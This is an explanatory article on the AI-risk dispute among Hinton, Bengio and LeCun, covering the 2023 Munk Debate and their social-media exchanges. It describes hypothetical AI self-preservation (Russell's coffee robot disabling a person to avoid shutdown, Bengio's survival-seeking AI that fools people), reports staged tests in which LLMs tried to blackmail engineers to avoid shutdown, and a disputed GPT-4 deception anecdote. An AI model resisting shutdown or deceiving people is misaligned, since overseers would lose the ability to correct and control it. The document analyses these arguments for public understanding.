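# Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: the public dispute over AI risk among the leaders of a CIFAR research program

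## What the three researchers shared, and what each says changed

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who developed deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the press often calls them the "godfathers of AI". For about twenty years they have belonged to the same research program at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that brings together scientists from different universities to work on long-range questions. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned that the technology the three built endangers humanity, and LeCun has publicly rejected that warning.

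All three are prominent researchers, so an outsider can't easily settle the dispute by asking who knows the subject best. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. CBS News described Bengio as the most cited scientist alive (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026). LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to direct its AI research.

The dispute is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. One route is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. The likelihood of losing control depends largely on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what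 its makers intend.

### The CIFAR program

Hinton met LeCun at a conference in Paris in 1985 and later became the outside adviser on LeCun's doctoral thesis. The examination was in French, which Hinton did not speak. He recalled in U of T News' *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of Computing', given to Hinton* that he understood only the equations. LeCun then worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto before moving to Bell Labs, where he built neural networks that could read handwriting. (A neural network is a large set of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of the connections.) Bengio also spent time at Bell Labs and got to know Hinton a few years later.

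The three researchers worked on neural networks, which went in and out of fashion. In a joint interview with the events company RE-WORK, Bengio recalled that companies rushed to exploit them for a time in the early 1990s. By the early 2000s most computer scientists had given up on them, though many psychologists had not. Hinton had come to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he went back to CIFAR with a proposal, written with Bengio, David Fleet and others, for a new program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It is now called Learning in Machines & Brains, and is referred to below as "the CIFAR program". Sandusky (2024) recounts in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that its founders wanted to learn how the brain interprets what it sees, and to use that to build machines "capable of learning in ways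 similar to humans". LeCun was an early member.

The program mostly gave them each other's company. Hinton told U of T News that the group met unofficially before a yearly conference in Vancouver. The few people at these meetings already knew the basics, so they could go straight to unpublished ideas. "The funding allowed us to work together again," he said. In 2005 the program started a week-long summer school with 28 students, and by Sandusky's count the school has since had more than 2,700.

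The program was never large. Brain Canada's *Learning in Machines and Brains*, an undated project page from the years when Bengio and LeCun ran the program together, lists 41 researchers. CIFAR funds its programs for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. The money comes mainly from the federal and provincial governments, and also from donors. A 2022 evaluation by the Government of Canada put CIFAR's budget for its core activities at about $21 million a year, which this program shared with many others.

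The bet on neural networks succeeded publicly in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their error rate was a little over half that of the next-best entry. Their network refined a type LeCun had been developing for years.

Hinton directed the program for roughly its first decade. CIFAR's biographical page *Geoffrey Hinton* gives 2013 as the end of his term, but its impact report for 2024–2025 gives 2014. Bengio and LeCun succeeded him as co-directors. Both still held the post in March 2019, according to Farrow's article for CIFAR, *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (2019).

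Bengio and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, were very likely the program's directors in June 2023, the month of the Munk Debate. Lerner (2022), in *Konrad Kording Appointed Co-Director the CIFAR Learning in Machines & Brains Program*, announced that Kording would start as co-director on April 1, 2022, and named Bengio as the other co-director, without mentioning LeCun. The Canadian Mathematical Society still described Bengio as co-director when it advertised his lecture for the winter of 2023. LeCun was therefore probably not a co-director when his public dispute with Bengio took off that year. By June 2023, Hinton had been a Distinguished Fellow, an honorary rank, for at least four years.

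Bengio had stepped down by November 2024, when ELLIS (2024), a European network of AI researchers, reported on a program meeting in Toronto and named Kording and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind as directors. They still direct the program, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*. Bengio chairs the advisory committee, LeCun is an advisor and Hinton remains a Distinguished Fellow. The dispute has not driven any of them out of the program. Bengio and LeCun posed for the same group photograph at the Toronto meeting, well over a year into the argument.

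### What they wrote together

The three men published two joint accounts of their field. The first, "Deep Learning", appeared in Nature in 2015. Engineers building systems to recognize images or speech had long chosen by hand which features the systems should look for. The paper's central claim was that a network with many layers could learn those features from data, by one general procedure, and do better. The three expected the next major advances to come from combining this kind of learning with complex reasoning.

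Their Turing lecture, published as *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), contrasts two traditions. In the older, logic-inspired tradition, researchers write down symbols and rules of inference, and the machine reasons by applying the rules. In the brain-inspired tradition, which was theirs, the machine represents each symbol as a vector, a long list of numbers that it learns from data. Similar things end up with similar vectors. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close, whatever the network has learned about one carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule.

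Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers so that they learn their own internal representations from data. Training uses an objective function, which measures how well the network is performing. For each connection, the computer works out how a small change in strength would affect that measure. It then adjusts all the connections slightly in the direction that improves performance, and repeats this over many examples. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun called it "very surprising" that such a simple method worked so well once it had enough data and computing power.

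The three researchers also acknowledged what deep learning could not yet do. Systems in 2021 needed far more labeled examples, or far more trial and error, than a person needs to learn the same thing. They performed poorly when conditions differed from those in training. They did best at what psychologists call system 1 tasks, which feel effortless, such as recognizing an object. Work on system 2 tasks, which take a deliberate sequence of steps, was "still in its infancy". The three wrote that making networks bigger would help a lot, but that there were "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone".

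LeCun has built much of his later position on one of their arguments about the first deficiency. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits of information, so a label from a thousand categories gives the network at most about 10 bits. A reward in trial-and-error learning carries similarly little. Video carries vastly more, and humans and animals seem to pick up most of their background knowledge just by watching. The obvious remedy is to hide part of the data and train the network to fill in the gap. This works well with text, because the network can assign a probability to each word in a fixed list. It is much harder with video, because nobody can list every way a scene might continue. The three researchers called the proper handling of those possibilities "essentially an unsolved problem".

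Applied to text, this method produced the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next word, then tuned to answer questions and carry out tasks. The lecture's example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The authors described that number as tiny compared with the number of synapses in a human brain.

They did not discuss catastrophic risk in the lecture. Two years before the dispute, all three had publicly agreed on what AI lacked, and a reader could have found their assessment reassuring, since machines without such basic abilities were presumably a long way from outwitting people. Hinton and Bengio later gave up roughly that inference. The assessment is also at least partly out of date, since LLMs that work through problems step by step are now ordinary products.

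### Bengio

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022. On March 29, 2023, Bengio joined hundreds of others in signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Neither Hinton nor LeCun signed this "pause letter".

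In a passage quoted in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, Bengio wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that progress had since accelerated unexpectedly. In an Associated Press report that Fortune carried on May 3, 2023, he said his main concern at the time was the misuse of chatbots to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks and destabilize democracies.

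Three and a half years later, Bengio (2026) gave a less flattering account in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter in the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he wrote, explaining that he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. ChatGPT changed his mind by showing him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knows how to control. He then redirected his career to reducing the risk, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design.

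The two accounts are compatible but have different implications. In the 2023 version, Bengio changed his view because new evidence came in. In the 2026 version, he had avoided arguments that had been available for years, and the evidence mattered partly because it made them impossible to avoid. The later version calls for some caution because it is a recollection, and Bengio was using it to persuade employees of AI companies, whom he saw as facing the same temptation, to quit. Still, it is an admission against his own interest, and money does not explain his avoidance, since the Associated Press noted in 2023 that he was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a technology giant. He attributes it to attachment to the work, which all three men presumably had.

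### Hinton

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, at 75, to speak more freely. That week he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason. In remarks reported by Fortune, he said these systems would learn to manipulate people from everything people had written, including Machiavelli, so a system with no direct control over anything could still "get us to pull levers". He was not sure there was a solution. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on the wiki page *Yoshua Bengio*, quotes him as saying he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years "until quite recently", and now expected it in perhaps 20 or less.

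In interviews that spring Hinton also gave a technical reason, which was that digital networks can share what they learn more easily than brains can. A digital network stores everything it has learned as numbers, the strengths of its connections. Thousands of identical copies can therefore run on different machines, learn from different data, and combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. No two brains are wired alike, so people can pass on knowledge only through language or demonstration, which is slow. Hinton pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any single person, although it had far fewer connections than a brain. For decades he had assumed that making networks more like brains would make them better, which was the founding idea of the CIFAR program. He now suspected that digital networks might already be better learners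 than brains.

This argument is about how much machines could come to know, and how fast. By itself, it gives no reason to think they would act against people. To conclude that AI poses an existential risk, Hinton also needs the premise that the alignment problem is hard and may stay unsolved, which is the premise LeCun has mostly attacked.

Others objected to Hinton's timing. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained to the Associated Press that he had not spoken out during his decade at the company, even after 2020, when it forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of LLMs. She thought he was skipping over discrimination and abuse that were already happening "to worry about something farther off".

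On May 30, 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, but LeCun did not. The signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in BetaKit's *A|I*). Hemmadi (2023), in *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of 'risk of extinction' from AI*, counted more than 350 signatories, including OpenAI head Sam Altman.

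### LeCun

LeCun reports no change of mind. By November 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, was describing him as the third "father of deep learning", who had pushed back against the others' theories and recommendations. He attributes the split to Hinton and Bengio abruptly shortening their estimates of when machines would match people. He says he had been thinking about the question for years and saw nothing in chatbots that changed his answer.

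The first half of that claim is hardly in dispute, since Hinton and Bengio both say they revised their timelines. The second half is harder to assess. Someone who has thought about a question for years is somewhat less likely to be swept up by an impressive product, but Bengio had also known the arguments for years and says he still dismissed them for bad reasons. In LeCun's favor, he has stayed closest of the three to what they wrote together in 2021 about the limits of scaling. He expects LLMs to give way to a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI.

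## The Munk Debate of June 2023

About three weeks after Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Bengio and LeCun debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series. The audience votes before and after the speeches, and the side that gains votes wins. The event sold out Roy Thomson Hall on June 22, 2023, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

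Bengio argued for the motion alongside Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. LeCun argued against it alongside Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. She is not the Margaret Mitchell who had criticized Hinton. Hinton did not debate.

Tegmark spoke first, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell. Each had six minutes, as Karl von Wendt (2023) recounts in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. They then gave short rebuttals, held about 40 minutes of open discussion, and made closing statements. The debaters explained their reasoning more fully in interviews with the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, just before the event. Griffiths (2023) published the transcripts in The Hub, a Canadian online publication.

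### The case for the resolution

Bengio started from misuse. He thought AI smarter than people could be a few years away, and he considered it "almost certain" that once such systems were powerful and easy to obtain, somebody would use them to cause a catastrophe, out of malice or a poor understanding of the technology. His argument depends very little on the machine's aims, but it does require wide access. That access is partly a matter of choice, and Bengio and LeCun have since quarreled over whether developers should publish their models' parameters.

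Bengio's argument about loss of control relies on instrumental subgoals, which are aims, such as staying switched on, that are useful for almost any other aim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often illustrates the idea with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Bengio extended this reasoning, arguing that a system that needs to survive also benefits from controlling its surroundings, including people, so it might try to please or fool them even without hating anyone.

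Bengio thought people are bad at writing the instructions that might prevent all this, because any objective they write down will differ somewhat from what they intend. For instance, a company that wants satisfied readers might reward a system for clicks and end up with one that enrages people. He cited evidence of this problem from economics and from more than a decade of work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He expected the mismatch to grow as systems became more capable.

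The subgoal argument shows that survival would be useful to such a system, but not that the system would pursue it, or how hard. A chess program needs electricity to win, but it has no notion of a power switch. The argument therefore applies only to systems that understand their own situation and can plan around it, and Bengio readily agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. In a later session, covered in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton pointed to LLMs that had tried to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown. Those incidents happened in staged tests, so they are decent evidence that LLMs can behave this way but poor evidence of how often they would outside a test.

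Bengio did not claim to know when superhuman AI would arrive. He wanted to start preparing immediately, whether it took three years or thirty, because governments had taken decades to do very little about climate change. Von Wendt at first wrote that Bengio put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in a comment under the article, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and was not his own estimate of the risk of catastrophe. He had got it by asking reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop to raise their hands, and most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety.

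Tegmark described three routes to catastrophe:

- **Rogue AI.** A system relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't match people's goals. Humans have mostly driven other species extinct in this way, as a by-product of something else, such as clearing a rainforest for money.
- **Malicious use.** The system obeys its owner perfectly, but the owner wants to kill as many people as possible, as some mass shooters do.
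- **Competition.** Companies that replace workers and then executives with AI beat those that don't. The same happens to armies and governments. People end up with no control and no economic use, although nobody intended it.

Tegmark thought the third route was the most obvious and the least discussed. It is also the hardest for LeCun's side to answer, because every machine in it could do exactly what its owner asks. It requires AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, including running things. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, discussing the debate on the podcast MLST, complained that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction. That complaint is fair for the first route, where he offered an analogy with extinct species but said little about how a machine would win. Tegmark was also too ready to treat the danger as imminent. He told Griffiths that many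 people expected superhuman intelligence, which he defined as AI better than people at all jobs, within two years or even one. It had not arrived by mid-2025.

### The case against it

LeCun mainly argued that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. Engineers put enormous resources into jet engines, and passengers now fly without worrying about them. In 1930 nobody could have explained how to make one safe, because nobody had yet built one. LeCun thought people who can't imagine how to control human-level AI are in the same position as people in 1930 thinking about jet engines.

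He also rejected the idea that such AI would suddenly emerge. He said engineers would begin with systems far less intelligent than people, run them on isolated computers where they could switch them off, and make them smarter in stages. If nobody could make them safe, "we're just not going to build it". He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous.

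The analogy works well as a warning against judging a design that doesn't exist, but less well as a forecast. Jets became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes, and no crash ever threatened their ability to try again. An AI system that could hide its aims or resist a shutdown might not allow a second attempt. LeCun's gradual approach is reasonable if good behavior at one level of ability predicts good behavior at the next, but it might not, because a system too weak to escape looks the same from outside as one that would not try to. Simply stopping was an option with nuclear cars because they offered nobody a decisive advantage, but nuclear weapons did offer one, and several countries built them.

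LeCun's second argument was that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire, he said, because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like chimpanzees and baboons. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they don't live that way and have no desire to dominate anyone. The smartest humans are also not usually the ones who want to lead. Engineers could therefore build intelligent machines that are subservient and have no desire to dominate.

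This is a good reply to science fiction, but it largely fails to address Bengio's argument. The machine he describes seeks control because control helps with whatever else it is doing, so his argument still applies to a machine without the primate instinct. LeCun must also argue that designers can give a machine objectives that don't lead it to seek control, or constraints that reliably prevent it from doing so.

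On misuse, LeCun said that people have had to defend themselves against bad actors since the first tools. He argued that the good people will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. He pointed to social networks, which already rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. But a social network can still function if it misses some hateful posts, whereas failing to stop a single engineered pandemic might be enough to cause a catastrophe. His argument also depends on the defenders being able to control their own powerful AI, so it can't be used to show that the alignment problem is manageable.

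Mitchell mainly objected that there was no evidence. She told Griffiths that existing systems have no desires or agency of their own, and that people project these onto anything that talks. Her example was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. When she looked into it, she found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a person had prompted it throughout, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in.

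She considered bad actors the only plausible route to disaster, and doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful means of destruction. Complex societies can be fragile, but their institutions and technologies provide layers of protection against a sudden shock, and an attacker would have to get through all of them. She worried that talk of extinction could cause people to lose some of AI's benefits, and said it was "great marketing" for companies to call their products that powerful.

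Mitchell also argued that the standard story of a misaligned superintelligence is incoherent. In her view, a machine that wiped out humanity because it took an instruction too literally would lack common sense, and so should not be called superintelligent. She had made the same case against Russell in an earlier Munk podcast. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued there that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean even when their instructions are incomplete.

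Mitchell's argument about common sense is her weakest, because a system could understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist does with his victims. Her point about resilience works well against a single attack, but less well against Tegmark's third route, in which the institutions themselves gradually hand over control. She responded to that route by doubting that AI would become capable enough in the near future. Her CAPTCHA example holds up best, and it is a good reason to check how much human prompting was involved in any alarming anecdote, including the blackmail tests. However, evidence about GPT-4 can't settle what other systems would do.

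### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's case depends most on his claim to know roughly how to build a safe machine. In his opening statement he proposed objective-driven AI, a system that would use a world model to predict the results of its actions. It would compare possible plans and choose the one that best meets its built-in objectives while satisfying safety constraints. An LLM, by contrast, produces its answer one word at a time without checking it against a goal.

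LeCun had sketched the design in a paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The intrinsic cost module contains the objectives and reduces the state of the world to a single number measuring the system's "discomfort". The system is designed to keep that number low over the long run. The trainable critic learns to predict future discomfort, so the system can evaluate plans whose effects come later. LeCun suggested that designers could build in something like pain and hunger, along with curiosity, pleasure in human company and dislike of human suffering. The system must not be able to alter the intrinsic cost module, to prevent a drift toward bad behavior.

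Steven Byrnes, who researches the motivations of brain-like AI full-time, examined this proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argued first that several of the suggested drives lead directly to the subgoals Bengio fears. Suppose a robot feels hunger when its battery runs low. If it realizes that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to manipulate them or to secure a power supply nobody else controls. Removing hunger and pain wouldn't solve this. The system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to gain resources and avoid interference.

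Byrnes then asked how anyone would program the drives for kindness. The paper has only a few phrases on this, so he guessed that people might label video frames according to whether the humans in them look happy, are praising the robot or are in pain. Engineers would then train a network on the labels and fix it permanently inside the cost module. But such a network might give its highest score to a roomful of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for keeping the drug flowing.

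Behind that lurid example is an ordinary technical problem, the weakness on unfamiliar inputs that LeCun had acknowledged in the Turing lecture. The scoring network would have to evaluate situations nobody had labeled, and the critic plans nobody had tried. Worse, because the system searches for the plan with the lowest predicted discomfort, it is in effect searching for cases where the prediction is too low. Making the module unalterable prevents tampering, but it also prevents anyone from correcting its mistakes.

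LeCun can reasonably reply that his paper was a vision for research in which every part was unfinished, so it would be odd to expect a finished account of motivation alone. Human brains show that an intelligent system can have kind motives. Engineers might also not need to write down kindness. They could start with narrower constraints that are easier to specify and test, such as a limit on the force a robot may use near people, and add more as they learn from weak systems. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might address his objections.

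Byrnes anticipated part of this when he compared the project to engineering a new intelligent species and leaving for later the question of whether it would care about humans. He thought the rest of the work should stop until somebody answered that question. Narrow constraints don't obviously meet his objection either, since a capable planner will look for harmful plans that the constraints don't cover. This doesn't prove that LeCun's design would be dangerous, but nobody has shown it to be safe. LeCun came close to admitting this when he told Griffiths that he had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A moment later he said that he wasn't worried because he had a solution, although his earlier statement doesn't support that conclusion.

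### Common ground, and LeCun's forecast

Bengio and LeCun agreed on more than the debate format suggested. Both thought human-level AI was possible, and according to von Wendt, both expected that machines could surpass people in the foreseeable future. Both also thought LLMs lacked essential ingredients, above all reasoning and planning, as they had written with Hinton in 2021. They disagreed about whether engineers would solve the control problem as a normal part of building the machines. LeCun denied the threat because he expected that they would, while Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. The resolution didn't specify whether it meant the danger before or after such efforts, so part of the disagreement was about wording.

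LeCun and his partner, Mitchell, disagreed on some questions. Mitchell rested much of her case on the expectation that AI would stay below human level for a long time, while LeCun accepted that superhuman AI would come and promised that it would be docile. Tegmark and Bengio agreed more closely, though Tegmark stressed competition and put the probability of catastrophe above 10%, while Bengio gave no number of his own. LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million.

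LeCun also bet that LLMs of the ChatGPT type would disappear within five years, by June 2028, because developers would replace them with more controllable systems that can reason and perhaps plan. As of December 2026, he looks very likely to lose the bet. LLMs still underlie the leading AI products, and developers have extended them so that they can work through long chains of reasoning, use other software, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

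LeCun was right that people would want systems that reason, but so far he has been wrong that building them would require a different design. In a talk covered in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he argued that LLMs spend a fixed amount of computation on every response and can't think at length about hard problems. That doesn't fit models that write out their reasoning, which can take many more steps on a hard question than on an easy one. He still expected human-level AI within five to ten years, probably from other architectures.

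The forecast matters to the debate because LeCun also conceded that LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He was reassured because he thought that scaling wouldn't lead there and that something safer would replace LLMs first. By his own reasoning, his position becomes less reassuring the further LLMs advance without a replacement.

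### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening. Griffiths tried a show of hands, but von Wendt could see no clear majority among the people seated behind the stage, and the organizers emailed ballots to the audience.

Von Wendt skipped to the end of the video and reported the result he found there, 61% to 39%, in his article. That was probably an early count. A commenter later pointed out that the organizers had updated their page to 64% for the resolution and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3% swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives the swing as 4%, a difference that rounding could explain.

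So LeCun's side won under the rules, although nearly two-thirds of those who voted still disagreed with it. The three-point swing is weak evidence even of persuasion. The first vote took place in the hall and the second by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people replied. If LeCun's supporters were slightly more likely to reply, that alone could account for the swing.

The larger side also has more supporters to lose. If both teams had been equally persuasive and each had won over 9% of the other's supporters, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost about six points and gained about three, finishing at 64%, which was the final result. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to conclude that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, because three points is the net change and many more people may have switched in opposite directions.

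## Arguments on social media, 2019 to 2026

More than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook about much of what they later debated in Toronto.

### The Facebook thread of 2019

LeCun was already arguing his side on Facebook by 2016. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) answered a half-joking post in which LeCun said a robot takeover would take a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, LeCun (2019) argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". He posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell replied with his example of a coffee-fetching robot. A forum user saved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental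 Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

In Russell's example, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell called it a simple mathematical observation that the robot will press the button. Suppose the coffee is worth R and the chance that the person switches the robot off is p. The robot's expected reward is (1 − p)R if it leaves the person alone and R if it presses the button. Pressing is better by pR, which is above zero however small p is, so the robot will press the button even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

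LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. In the toy example, the designers can add a safeguard by subtracting a penalty C for disabling a person, and the robot then leaves the person alone whenever C is larger than pR. But the designers have to think of the penalty first. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong financial reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

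As fallbacks, LeCun argued that engineers could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, as societies do with laws, and that any machine is open to physical attack. He also claimed that a machine built only to neutralize a rogue one would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. He offered little support for this claim. A specialized chess program is built for a known game, but a defender against a rogue AI might face attacks its designers didn't foresee.

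Zador doubted that killing people would often be the robot's best strategy, since people would retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation could just as easily put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

The most concrete exchange was about Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, which he took as evidence that people do fix bad objectives. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a system connected to billions of people had been running on the wrong objective. They agreed on what had happened, but the example can't settle their dispute because Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction.

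Bengio mostly acted as a mediator. He pressed LeCun to answer Russell, summarized both sides, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. Bengio also granted that people can shape a machine's objectives far more directly than another person's.

Bengio was less impressed when LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. LeCun based the idea on the generative adversarial network, in which one network judges another's output. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that optimizing against a fixed one doesn't work. Byrnes later made a similar objection to LeCun's design. Near the end, LeCun suggested they could all agree to update objectives whenever bad effects emerged. The transcript ends with Bengio's reply that as agents become more powerful,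 their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

LeCun held his position before ChatGPT, but Bengio held only part of his. Bengio already worried about misaligned objectives, misuse, and too much power in one company's hands. He also thought machines able to defeat human control were not close, and he agreed with LeCun that the real issues were different from the Terminator scenarios in the press. Bengio later recalled on his website that reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book had made him more aware of a possible existential risk. That fits his later admission that he knew the arguments and kept them at a distance. Hinton took no part in the thread.

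### LeCun's appeal and Bengio's answer

By October 2023 Bengio was no longer mediating. That month LeCun posted on Facebook, urging what he called a silent majority of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He was addressing those who either disbelieved the extinction scenarios or thought humans could make AI safe, and who saw open source as the best way to do so. ("Open source" in these arguments mostly means open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.) The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat, and Bengio answered it point by point.

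He began by saying that the issue was prudence, whatever anyone believed about particular scenarios, and that nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe around powerful AI with the wrong aims. He also said that better engineering wouldn't stop people from deliberately giving machines a drive for self-preservation. Some people, including the computer scientist Rich Sutton, seemed to him to want humanity to welcome machines as its successors, and might do so. LeCun's argument at the Munk Debate assumed that whoever builds the machines will want them docile.

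Bengio agreed that people have a choice in how AI develops. But he estimated that the field was investing 50 to 100 times as much in making AI more capable as in safety and governance, which would put the safety share at 1% to 2%. That month, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments raise that share to a third of their AI research budgets, VentureBeat reported. LeCun replied that a lot of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable. He and Bengio were probably counting different things. LeCun sees safety as part of building a product that works, so he counts ordinary reliability work. Bengio wanted research on how to control systems more capable than people, which very little of that work addresses.

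Bengio's last point was that publishing the parameters of very powerful models would be like handing out dangerous weapons to everyone. He noted that governments don't let just anyone build nuclear bombs, handle dangerous pathogens or fly passenger jets. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, sided with Bengio. Bengio added that restricting access could reduce the harm even if it couldn't eliminate the risk.

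### Lobbying and open-weight models

The quarrel then moved to X and got more personal. On October 29, Tegmark asked LeCun for arguments instead of "snark and corporate lobbying". In posts collected by DailyAI, LeCun answered that the lobbyists were the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that they wanted rules that would shut out competitors. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research.

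Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar charge in a newspaper interview. He said some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". They did have a motive. A leaked Google memo from earlier that year conceded that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

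Hinton replied on October 31 that Ng's theory didn't fit his own decision to leave Google so he could speak freely about the threat. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes LeCun's answer that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping those who wanted to put AI under lock and key.

Hinton's reply is good evidence that he was sincere, and it refutes the idea that the fear is only a corporate invention. It doesn't answer LeCun's charge that companies exploit a sincere fear. But even if LeCun was right about that, the fear could still be justified, just as a drug company may profit from warnings about a disease that really is dangerous. LeCun's own employer also had a stake, since Meta was publishing its models and stood to lose from restrictions on them. He boasted that at least one big company wasn't "lying" about existential risk, then withdrew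 the word and said some of the leaders were genuinely worried, but wrong.

In his best-known post of that week, Hinton criticized LeCun's claim that the good people will have the stronger AI. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. LeCun replied that he didn't see the relevance and that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", as quoted in Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*.

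The comparison is relevant in one respect. As with an engineered pandemic, one bomb that gets through is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many bombs the defenders have. Publishing a model's parameters is also almost irreversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot or block a dangerous user, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can try to train the safeguards out of it.

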